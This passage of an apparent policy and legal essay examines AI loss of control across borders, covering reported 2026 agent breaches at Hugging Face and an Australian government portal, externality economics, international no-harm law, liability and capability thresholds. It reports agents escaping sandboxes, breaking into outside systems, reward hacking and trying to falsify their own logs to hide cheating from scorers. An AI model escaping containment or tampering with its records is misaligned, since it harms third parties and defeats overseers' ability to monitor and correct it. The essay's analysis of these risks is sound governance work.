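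The July breach shows that agents can cross from one company's network into another's, but it does not quite show harm across a border. The technical steps would presumably have been the same if Hugging Face had been a foreign company, but the politics might have been different. Schneier on Security asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concludes that "this would be an international crisis".

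### Other incidents in 2026

Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped before the Hugging Face breach. Booth reports that Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had shut down a different internal deployment after realising that the agent had left its sandbox. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

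After the breach, OpenAI used AI to search millions of records of model runs, including the models' written reasoning, for similar behaviour. In late July it said it had found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests, but nothing as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders repeatedly found incidents that OpenAI had not announced. One affected the German wiki, and another affected RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their AI's role in the RubyGems incident only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. Even a search through millions of records can miss an incident, so the public list is probably incomplete. It probably also over-represents developers that look for such incidents and publish what they find, so it is a poor basis for comparing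 companies.

### Loss of control or a weak sandbox?

Booth writes that observers consider the July breach the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers have long worried about. In an interview with Booth, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one.

Others see an ordinary security failure presented as an exciting story. The law professor Kate Klonick makes the fullest version of this argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Lawfare, 2026). She points out that OpenAI turned off its own safeguards and built the sandbox that failed, and argues that its account of unstoppable models doubles as advertising. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the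 AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that one that lets a model connect to a package server is not sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

This second reading explains how the agents got out and why they had so much time. OpenAI's technical report, published a month after Klonick wrote, supports much of what she suspected. Staff saw warning signs and continued, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate shared a server, and the employee who spoke to Booth said that nobody monitored test runs by default. Hugging Face had also made mistakes. According to noze, one stolen credential gave access to several groups of machines because a shared account had far too many permissions. OpenAI also found in later experiments that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT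 could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own measurement, but if it is roughly right, the decision to remove those safeguards made a large difference.

Klonick goes too far, though, when she says that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found a new one through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A weak sandbox also can't explain why the agents tried to leave it. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Many also researched how to alter the records of their own actions to hide the cheating from the scorer. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts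 it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally saw. The disagreement matters because developers depend on those logs to investigate incidents.

Hobbhahn's reading explains this behaviour better, provided that "loss of control" does not imply that the agents were hostile to people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's training had rewarded them for passing tests by unintended means. The breach fits the European Commission's definition of loss of control, but probably not the narrower one that Bengio and colleagues use.

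The two readings lead to different remedies. Klonick wants incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal testing. She objects to a legal requirement for a kill switch because it would solve a problem that this incident did not reveal. She is right on the facts of July. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but it did not know that it needed to until eleven days after they reached the internet. Her remedies would do less to contain a model that keeps looking for new ways out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that lobbies on AI, told Booth that developers should strengthen containment and also prepare for the possibility that even the best practices are not good enough.

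## How loss of control crosses borders, and how it differs from misuse

An AI system that nobody controls can do damage abroad in at least five ways, which differ in how much the affected state could do about them on its own.

### Five routes

The most direct route is *network access*. Many computers accept requests from any country, so an agent running in one state can send commands to a machine in another. This happened to Australia on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which delivers public health and welfare payments. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an agency's general inbox, as Siew reports in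 *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the data "non-sensitive" but said there would be "legal consequences". The known damage was slight, but this is a clearer case of an agent crossing a border than the German wiki incident.

Australia could presumably have secured the portal better, but it seems to have depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach. The breach led to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review covers some things Australia can change alone, such as how agencies share information, but also matters such as cooperation with AI firms, which may be foreign and may have little reason to help.

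An agent can also work from *rented foreign servers*. In July, OpenAI's agents launched much of their attack from another company's cloud platform. If such a platform is in a third country, the victim cannot switch it off and the developer may not be able to, so they must persuade the cloud company or its government to act. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied files to new servers after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights. Identity checks protect other countries only if cloud companies everywhere carry them out.

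With *products used worldwide*, a faulty model is already in every country where people use it. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can cause failures in many sectors at once. Most of these models come from the United States, which produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024, or China, which produced 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Switching to a competitor's model may not help much, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

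A government's ban on a product applies only within its own borders. When the Grok chatbot was generating sexualised deepfakes, according to an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, each country acted under its own law and at its own pace, and Grok could continue to generate them for users elsewhere. That was misuse, but a ban would have the same limit if the developer had lost control of the product. It would remove the local copies but would not stop an agent attacking from abroad.

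*Shared infrastructure* can expose a country even if the agent never touches a computer there, because the agent could disable a cloud platform or payment network that local companies depend on. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even states that govern AI well remain exposed in this way. Backups and alternative suppliers reduce the danger, but few countries could afford to duplicate everything they use.

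Finally, the harm may be *so large that no country escapes it*, as in a pandemic or a worldwide banking collapse. This is the most speculative route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence, including how the failure begins, how it spreads and why people fail to interrupt it. People are dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even a severe disaster in one country does not automatically become a global one.

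### The argument for treating loss of control separately

All five routes are open to people as well as to uncontrolled machines, so they do not by themselves justify separate international rules for loss of control. The argument for such rules goes as follows:

1. An uncontrolled system needs no accomplice in the country it harms.
2. There is no perpetrator whom anyone could deter or arrest.
3. The means of prevention lie with the developer and its government.
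4. The affected state therefore cannot protect itself alone.

Misuse can also cross borders, as with cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, while many failures of control never leave the company where they begin. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) discuss the weaponisation of AI and loss of control side by side. They say governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe from global risks like these without cooperation.

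The point about accomplices is true, but the contrast only holds for crimes that need a person on the spot, such as a fraud in which somebody has to collect cash. A criminal can break into a foreign computer without help from anyone nearby, and an engineered virus can spread without accomplices once someone has released it.

Misuse is more likely than loss of control to have a culprit in the victims' own country. A criminal in Brazil might use an American model to defraud other Brazilians, and the Brazilian police could arrest the criminal without asking the United States for help. If an uncontrolled agent in the United States did the same damage, nobody in Brazil would be responsible for it. This is only a difference of degree, because a lot of cybercrime comes from abroad.

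The claim that there is no perpetrator is stronger. Deterrence works by threatening someone who is deciding whether to do harm. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Graham Webster of Stanford University says that the United States and China could already seriously damage each other with cyberattacks, but that this would put them in the conditions of war. That is presumably a large part of why neither does it. A criminal may similarly fear prison, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign portal to answer a test question is not weighing the risk of war or prison.

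Police cooperation is also designed for cases with a culprit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for joint investigations and evidence collection against AI misuse, using the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as its example. Just Security describes the convention's 24-hour contact network as an exception to the general lack of channels for a rapid international response to AI harms. But only member states can use the network, and only for specific law-enforcement purposes that are poorly suited to a breach nobody intended.

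But there are people behind an uncontrolled system, even if none of them wanted the damage. Someone at OpenAI decided to run the tests, and Albanese threatened the company with legal consequences. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. States are also hard to hold responsible. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm.

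Loss of control differs from misuse in that no perpetrator intends the harm. Courts and regulators can still make developers more careful beforehand, but once the system is out of control, there is nobody to threaten or bargain with. In a ransomware attack, the victim can pay the gang, and the gang's government can pressure it. Nobody can bargain with an engineered virus after its release, but until then the police can look for someone planning an attack. With loss of control there may be no such person at any stage, which makes it more like a reactor accident than a crime.

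The developer of a closed-weight model decides how to train it, what it can access and who monitors it. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of a UN scientific panel, said that the July breach had combined three ingredients of a loss of control: the agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, they were capable enough to pursue it, and their environment let them (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). A foreign government has no say over an agent's goals or capabilities and controls only its own part of the environment. Misuse often gives governments more chances to intervene. For example, a terrorist who wants to turn a model's advice into a pathogen still has to buy materials, and governments can control their sale.

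The July breach also provides the best evidence against this premise. Hugging Face detected and removed the agents before OpenAI knew they were its own. Good security protects a target whether the intruder is a person or a machine. Moreover, once a company has released a model's weights, the only people who can stop a given copy may be its operator and the operator's cloud provider, who could be anywhere, including in the affected state. A more accurate premise is that prevention lies mostly with whoever runs the system. This differs from misuse only in degree, though the difference is large for closed-weight models.

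Therefore, only some failures of control leave the affected state unable to protect itself alone. When a coding agent wipes its own company's database, other countries usually have no reason to get involved. They do have a reason when the agent can reach outside networks, when the product is used worldwide, or when they depend on infrastructure that the agent might damage. Serious misuse also leaves the affected state unable to protect itself alone, so this does not distinguish loss of control from misuse.

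The one remaining difference in kind is that nobody intends the harm from loss of control, and this affects which remedies work. Extradition treaties, police networks and threats of retaliation do little about an accident. Containment and a working off switch can help there, but they do little about a criminal who is using the system exactly as designed. Model evaluations and secure computer systems help with both problems. The difference may also matter for diplomacy, because presumably no government wants to lose control of its own AI, but some may quietly welcome their hackers' attacks on a rival. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that the Chinese and US governments may agree on controllability, though he expected them to negotiate only after a major incident. Webster saw common ground on misuse by criminals and terrorists, so loss of control is not the only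 possible subject of an agreement.

### What a safeguard is worth to the state that pays for it

Even a government that takes loss of control seriously may decide not to prevent it, because much of the damage would fall on other countries. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *externality*.

Suppose that a developer's agents have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A better containment system would remove this risk, but the source state or its companies would have to pay $20 million a year for it. The world as a whole would gain a net $80 million a year.

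Now suppose that the source state would bear a tenth of the losses. The safeguard saves it $10 million and costs it $20 million, so a government that considers only its own citizens will turn it down. The result depends on the share:

| Source state's share of world losses | Expected losses it avoids | Its gain or loss after paying $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | −$18 million |
| 10% | $10 million | −$10 million |
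| 20% | $20 million | 0 |
| 25% | $25 million | +$5 million |
| 50% | $50 million | +$30 million |
| 100% | $100 million | +$80 million |

In general, the safeguard is worthwhile for the world if the losses it prevents exceed its cost, but it is worthwhile for the source state only if that state's share of those losses exceeds the cost. Here the break-even share is 20 divided by 100, or 20%.

The developer also has too little financial reason to prevent the harm. If it would bear only 2% of a $100 million loss, it has a financial reason to spend up to $2 million on safety. A national regulator acting for a country that would bear 10% would make it spend up to $10 million. National regulation therefore leads to more spending on safety, but it still leaves out every safeguard that costs between $10 million and $100 million.

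Other countries could pay the source state to act. Together they stand to gain $90 million, and slightly more than $10 million would be enough. But if 90 countries each gain $1 million, each would prefer the other 89 to pay. Liability could also make the safeguard worth buying, if the source state or its developer had to compensate foreign victims for just over a ninth of their losses. Even that may be hard to achieve because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an externality can be controlled effectively only if the scope of regulatory coordination matches its reach. That seems too strong, since payments and liability could work in principle, but both would also need some cooperation between states.

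A source state's incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on its size. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of world output, so if a global disaster did damage in proportion to output, the United States would gain from buying the safeguard even if it counted only its own losses. A small country that hosts the servers would bear less than 1% of the damage and would lose more than $19 million on the same purchase. The incentive is therefore weakest when the damage falls mostly abroad or the source state is small.

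The problem remains when the stakes are higher. If expected losses were $10 billion, a state that would bear a tenth of them would spend $20 million to prevent them. It would still refuse a measure that cost $2 billion, such as a long delay in releasing a model, although the world would gain a net $8 billion.

All of this assumes that people know the probability of disaster, which they don't. A government that put it at one in 100,000 would expect the safeguard to save the world only $1 million, and would be right, on that estimate, to reject the safeguard. From the outside, a government that underestimates the risk looks much the same as one that is content for foreigners to bear it. Better evidence might persuade the first, but the second would need a different incentive.

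### Four reasons to make rules internationally

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) lists externalities as one of four factors that give states a reason to make rules together, along with regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving all or part of a business to avoid strict rules. *AI regulation*, a paper on competition between regulators, describes it as a game in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies either comply or try to escape the rules, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules to conduct beyond its borders. In the example above, if the safeguard also drove away business worth $15 million a year to the source state, its total cost would be $35 million and the break-even share would rise from 20% to 35%. Even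 if no company moves, a government may give up on a rule because it expects companies to leave.

*Uneven governance capacity* means some governments are much better than others at auditing and monitoring AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that countries with weak rules or little technical expertise may accidentally become sources of failures that spread abroad. During a loss of control, a country might host the servers involved but have no official who could get them switched off at night. An affected country might be unable to tell that an AI agent, rather than a human intruder, was in its systems. Outside expertise could help in either case, even if every country had the same rules.

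*Interoperability* is the extent to which different countries' rules work together. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical protocols, points out that one jurisdiction may classify an AI system as low risk and another as high risk, so developers have to repeat their assessments. Repeating them is mostly an expense for companies, but differences between countries become a safety problem if a warning means something different to the government that receives it than to whoever sent it. Under the definitions discussed earlier, for instance, a report of a "loss of control" could refer to an agent that broke a rule for an hour or to one that nobody can ever stop.

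Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, methods for showing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations' summary of this work, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, recommends leaving these four to national governments or internationalising them less.

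Four of the five areas with strong benefits clearly bear on loss of control. The exception is the origin of content, which has more to do with deepfakes and other misuse. Containment and shutdown are not on the list, although they could presumably come under risk management. The framework also covers what motivates states, which isn't always safety. The Centre for Future Generations describes interoperability as "essential for technological leadership", and a country could want that without worrying about uncontrolled agents.

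### The case against international rules

Bengio and colleagues list several drawbacks of international coordination. It limits national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules or adapt them to their own culture, economy and institutions. Negotiations can also drag on because governments have different priorities and values.

These drawbacks don't all count equally against rules on loss of control. Cultural fit matters a lot for privacy or offensive content, but much less for whether an operator can stop an agent that is attacking a foreign hospital. Sovereignty is affected with or without such rules, since a country that nobody consults about a dangerous system also loses some say over what happens on its territory.

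The loss of experimentation is more serious. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and one way to find out is for countries to try different ones. A bad rule in one country does limited damage, but a treaty could commit everyone to the same mistake. Slow negotiations make this worse, because AI capabilities improve from month to month while even national legislation often takes years.

In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon and Kemp use the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to ask whether one central body should govern AI. They warn that such a body could be slow and brittle, and that demanding rules are hard to combine with wide participation. They list efficiency and political power as advantages, and think a central body might deter "forum shopping", in which parties choose whichever institution suits them best. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*,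 Oweke sees more danger in the present patchwork of standards and frameworks, which can itself create and worsen cross-border harm.

*Position* supports international standards but concedes that they may entrench the largest companies and exclude firms from poorer countries that cannot afford to comply. This would be particularly unfair in the case of loss of control, because these countries are more likely to suffer the damage than to cause it. The paper proposes open standards that are cheap to implement, along with public help for those who lack the expertise.

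The trade-off between strict rules and wide participation may be easier to manage here than in most fields, because the United States and China produced almost nine-tenths of the notable models of 2024. An agreement between the two would cover most of the places where developers train and test new systems. It would not cover the servers in other countries that an agent might use, or the copies of open-weight models that people run elsewhere. For those, a modest rule that most countries accept would probably do more good than a strict one that binds only two.

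## What international law asks of the state where a system is developed

International law's no-harm rule already requires states to prevent activities on their territory, including private ones, from seriously harming other countries. The rule grew out of disputes about factory fumes and naval mines, and it gives states a legal reason to consider foreign losses they might otherwise ignore. It is not entirely clear whether the rule covers an AI agent that nobody controls, and the rule mostly leaves open who pays the victims.

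### From smelter fumes to the 2001 articles

The best-known case on cross-border harm concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State, and Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. It also set something like a performance standard for the smelter, which had to record the weather with instruments and keep its hourly emissions within limits.

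The Corfu Channel case concerned a state's responsibility for dangers it knows about in its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and that Albania should have warned the ships. Albania denied knowing about the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known because it watched the channel closely.

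The UN's International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts, turned the rule into a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but they are not a treaty and do not themselves bind any state. The underlying duty has a stronger legal basis, because the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that it is part of international law, at least for the environment.

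Article 3 requires the source state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of *due diligence*, so a state that took proper care has not broken the rule even if a disaster follows. But a state may be responsible for an accident at a private company if it was careless. After the Sandoz chemical company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry diligently enough.

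A state is responsible for its own failure to take care, even though an agent's actions are usually not attributable to it.

### The test of risk

The International Law Commission measures risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm. Its articles cover a high probability of significant harm, a low probability of disastrous harm, and cases in between, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. It must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or property.

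This test suits loss of control, where the worst outcomes are unlikely but enormous. The earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, would presumably meet it. A one-in-100,000 chance is harder to judge, and the Commission set no figures.

The legal test also covers harm that could have happened. The known damage from the Australian portal breach was probably not "significant", but the articles would still apply if the tests OpenAI was running could have led to much worse harm.

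### Applying the articles to a runaway agent

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which is the hardest condition for AI to meet. The Commission added this condition to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. It wanted the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity "in response to a natural law", without an intervening policy decision.

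An agent that shuts down a power station or a hospital's ventilators probably meets this condition. One that copies files from a government portal probably does not. A lawyer could argue that every change in a computer's memory is physical, but that reading would be too broad because it would also cover monetary policy, which central banks carry out by changing computer records.

In one of the Commission's examples, a stockpile of weapons may fall under the articles because the explosives could go off by accident. The possibility that a government might fire the weapons is not enough, since that would take a decision. The articles arguably fit loss of control better than misuse, because loss of control is more like the accident and misuse is more like the decision to fire. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's choice of target does not follow from a law of nature in the way an explosion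 does.

An affected state could also rely on the Corfu Channel rule, which does not explicitly require physical consequences. But it covers only what the source state knowingly allows.

*Knowledge.* Under the articles, a source state is judged by whether a properly informed observer would have seen the risk, so it cannot excuse itself simply by saying that it was unaware. States must also keep looking for risky activities, and an activity that was safe at first can become risky, as when an earthquake weakens a reservoir. But states are not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

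OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. For the Australian breach, the United States could argue that nobody expected an agent researching medicine spending to break into a foreign portal. That argument has some merit, although Anthropic had already disclosed an agent's unauthorised access in April. It would be much weaker for a breach today. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach three days after OpenAI disclosed it, so even distant governments soon knew what such agents could do.

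How much a state had to know was also controversial when the Commission was drafting its articles. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries objected to holding a state responsible for risks that a foreign company managed and that the state could not assess. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where an American company controlled the plant. A 1989 draft limited the duty to states that "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. A later version presumed this knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the developing countries. A small country that hosts servers for a foreign AI developer is in a similar position today, unlike the United States, which has its own testing institutes and most of the leading developers.

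The condition of jurisdiction or control is easiest to meet for the state where the developer works. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. "Control" here means a state's power over a place or activity, so a government still has its duty when the developer has lost control of the agent.

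Several states can have the duty at once. In the earlier example of the Brazilian hospital, the United States, Ireland and Singapore would each have to take care over the part of the activity on its own territory. The care required of each would differ. Singapore could hardly have assessed an agent that arrived on a rented server overnight, but it would have trouble justifying a failure to act once another government had warned it. With open-weight models, the main responsibility probably shifts to the states where people run the copies, although the decision to release the weights remains an activity in the developer's home state.

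### Assessment, notification and consultation

Under the articles, a risky activity also needs the source state's authorisation before it begins, and the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, share the relevant information and wait up to six months for their reply. It must then consult them if they ask. They cannot veto the activity, but if the talks fail and the source state goes ahead, it must take their interests into account.

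These steps were designed for projects like dams and chemical plants, and they fit AI badly. Most governments do not license the training or testing of models, so there is no decision for an assessment to inform. Six months is longer than the gap between some model releases. An agent with internet access could also affect almost any country, whereas a dam threatens the countries downstream.

The assessment seems the easiest to adapt. A government could require one before a developer tests agents with dangerous cyber abilities, and send other governments a summary. The articles let a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, although it must still cooperate in good faith. A state that relied heavily on this exception could leave its neighbours knowing very little. The articles also require the source state's government to give warning without delay in an emergency,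 whereas Australia learned of the portal breach from OpenAI.

### Technical standards as a measure of care

Due diligence is too vague by itself for a government to know what it must do, but technical standards can make it more precise. According to the International Law Commission, Article 3 obliges source states to adopt laws that incorporate accepted international standards, and those standards are a "necessary reference point" for judging whether a state's measures are suitable.

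The Institute of International Law, an association of legal scholars, adopted a more recent text, the resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). It lists five factors that determine how much care a state must take: the probability and degree of risk, scientific knowledge, available technologies, "relevant international rules and standards", and the state's capabilities and resources. Under the last factor, the United States or China would have to take more care than a country with a single data centre.

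The resolution is not binding, and it covers only the natural environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. But its reasoning about standards applies fairly well to AI, because it does not depend on the harm being environmental, and the Commission had reached a similar view in articles that also protect people and property. The rule that states must take precautions where harm may be serious or irreversible would be valuable for AI too, since in the worst cases nobody could regain control.

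Other parts of the resolution are harder to apply to AI. It lets any state object to a breach because the areas it protects belong to no single country. If a hospital in Brazil were attacked, normally only Brazil could bring a claim. The resolution also requires states to notify all other states of a risk. That rule would avoid having to work out which states an agent might affect, but the 2001 articles require notice only to the states likely to be affected.

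The larger difficulty is that AI has few suitable standards. If an international standard required developers to test cyber agents on networks with no route to the internet, a source state that let its companies ignore it would struggle to claim that it had taken all appropriate measures, even if the standard was voluntary. At present, an affected state could mostly point to process standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which a developer can follow and still lose control of an agent.

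Following a technical standard should not be enough to prove that a state exercised due diligence. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed damages from Britain for failing to stop British shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal was wary of this definition because it left out a state's duty to improve inadequate laws. The same objection applies to a weak AI standard, especially one that the regulated companies largely wrote. Due diligence also depends on scientific knowledge and available technology, so a state could follow every published standard and still be careless.

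### Who pays the victims

If the source state was careful, it has not broken the no-harm rule and owes no compensation under it. Even if it was careless, the claim belongs to the affected state, whose government might decline to bring it to avoid offending a powerful ally. The victims' other option is to sue the company.

The Commission saw this gap. Pemmaraju describes a proposal from the 1990s that would have made states liable for a lack of due diligence and operators liable for the harm regardless of fault. In 2006, the Commission dealt with compensation in a separate set of principles, which are also not binding. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, including by making operators liable without proof of fault.

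National law does not reliably fill the gap. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thinks a criminal case is unlikely to succeed because the company would have to have been at least reckless. In a civil case for negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Calo expects this to become easier because companies will find it harder to call such incidents unforeseeable now that they have begun to happen.

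Hugging Face said it would not sue for now. A public interest law group did sue OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). According to the law firm Jones Walker, a 2025 California statute, AB 316, prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

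These gaps matter more because the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Foreign victims face further obstacles. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* mentions uncertainty about which country's courts can hear a case and whose laws apply, and large differences in compensation. A Brazilian hospital might have to sue in California, or win in Brazil and then try to collect the money abroad.

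### Strict liability and its limits

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) points out that American law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities and argues that courts should apply it to advanced AI. Victims would then not have to show what a developer should have done differently inside a model that nobody fully understands. Technical standards would matter less in court, because following them would be no defence, but insurers might still require them.

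*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* considers how strict liability could work across borders, without proposing a specific institution. Its main model is nuclear power, where a reactor's operator is strictly liable and all claims go to that operator. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million, national funds at least another €500 million, and the member states jointly at least €300 million more. Another model is the no-fault scheme for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which reached people in countries with weak courts.

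Nuclear-style minimums would be far too low for a severe loss of control. They total €1.5 billion, while even the cheapest of Stix and colleagues' scenarios costs about $30 billion. The minimums would also do little to prevent a disaster. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing one and pays only the first €700 million, its expected cost is €700,000 a year, too little to justify buying the $20 million safeguard in the earlier example.

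The paper raises other objections. A reactor has one operator with a lot of capital, whereas an AI product may involve a developer, several intermediaries and a small start-up that could never pay compensation. Public money in a compensation fund could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the profits. Compulsory insurance might exclude poorer countries, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any joint fund hard to negotiate.

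Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, advocates three legal changes to hold AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Catastrophes are the harder problem because a company that causes one may go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage, and there may be no working court to order payment. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil suggests using punitive damages in smaller cases to make companies pay for the larger risks they irresponsibly took.

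Punitive damages could be very large. Suppose a developer's tests create an expected catastrophic loss of $100 million a year, and a smaller incident leads to a successful lawsuit once every ten years. The punitive damages in each lawsuit would have to be about $1 billion for the developer to bear the full cost of the risk. If the court thought a catastrophe a hundred times less likely, the figure would be $10 million. The proposal's most serious weakness seems to be that nobody can currently say which estimate is better. It may also be hard to apply in other countries, since many countries' courts do not award punitive damages.

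Others object to relying so heavily on liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence instead, and has argued with two co-authors that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. By contrast, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem. In theory, it does so by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. But for losses too large for any company to pay, preventive safeguards look more dependable than lawsuits.

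Liability also requires a defendant, and Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that it does not cover agents with no owner. If an agent kept running on stolen or abandoned servers and nobody could trace its developer, only a shared fund could compensate the victims. The fund's members would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which would bring back all the disagreements over how to define loss of control.

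## Requirements that do not depend on how capable a model is

A government that wants to show it took due care must first decide which AI systems its safety rules cover. Most existing rules base this on ability. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, or a stand-in such as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), at which extra safety duties begin. A *capability-independent requirement* applies because of how and where people use a system, or what it can access. For example, a rule for every model that can discover unknown software flaws uses a capability threshold, while a rule for every AI system connected to a power grid is capability-independent.

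### How threshold rules work

The simplest thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

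Developers can estimate the number of operations needed to train a model before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

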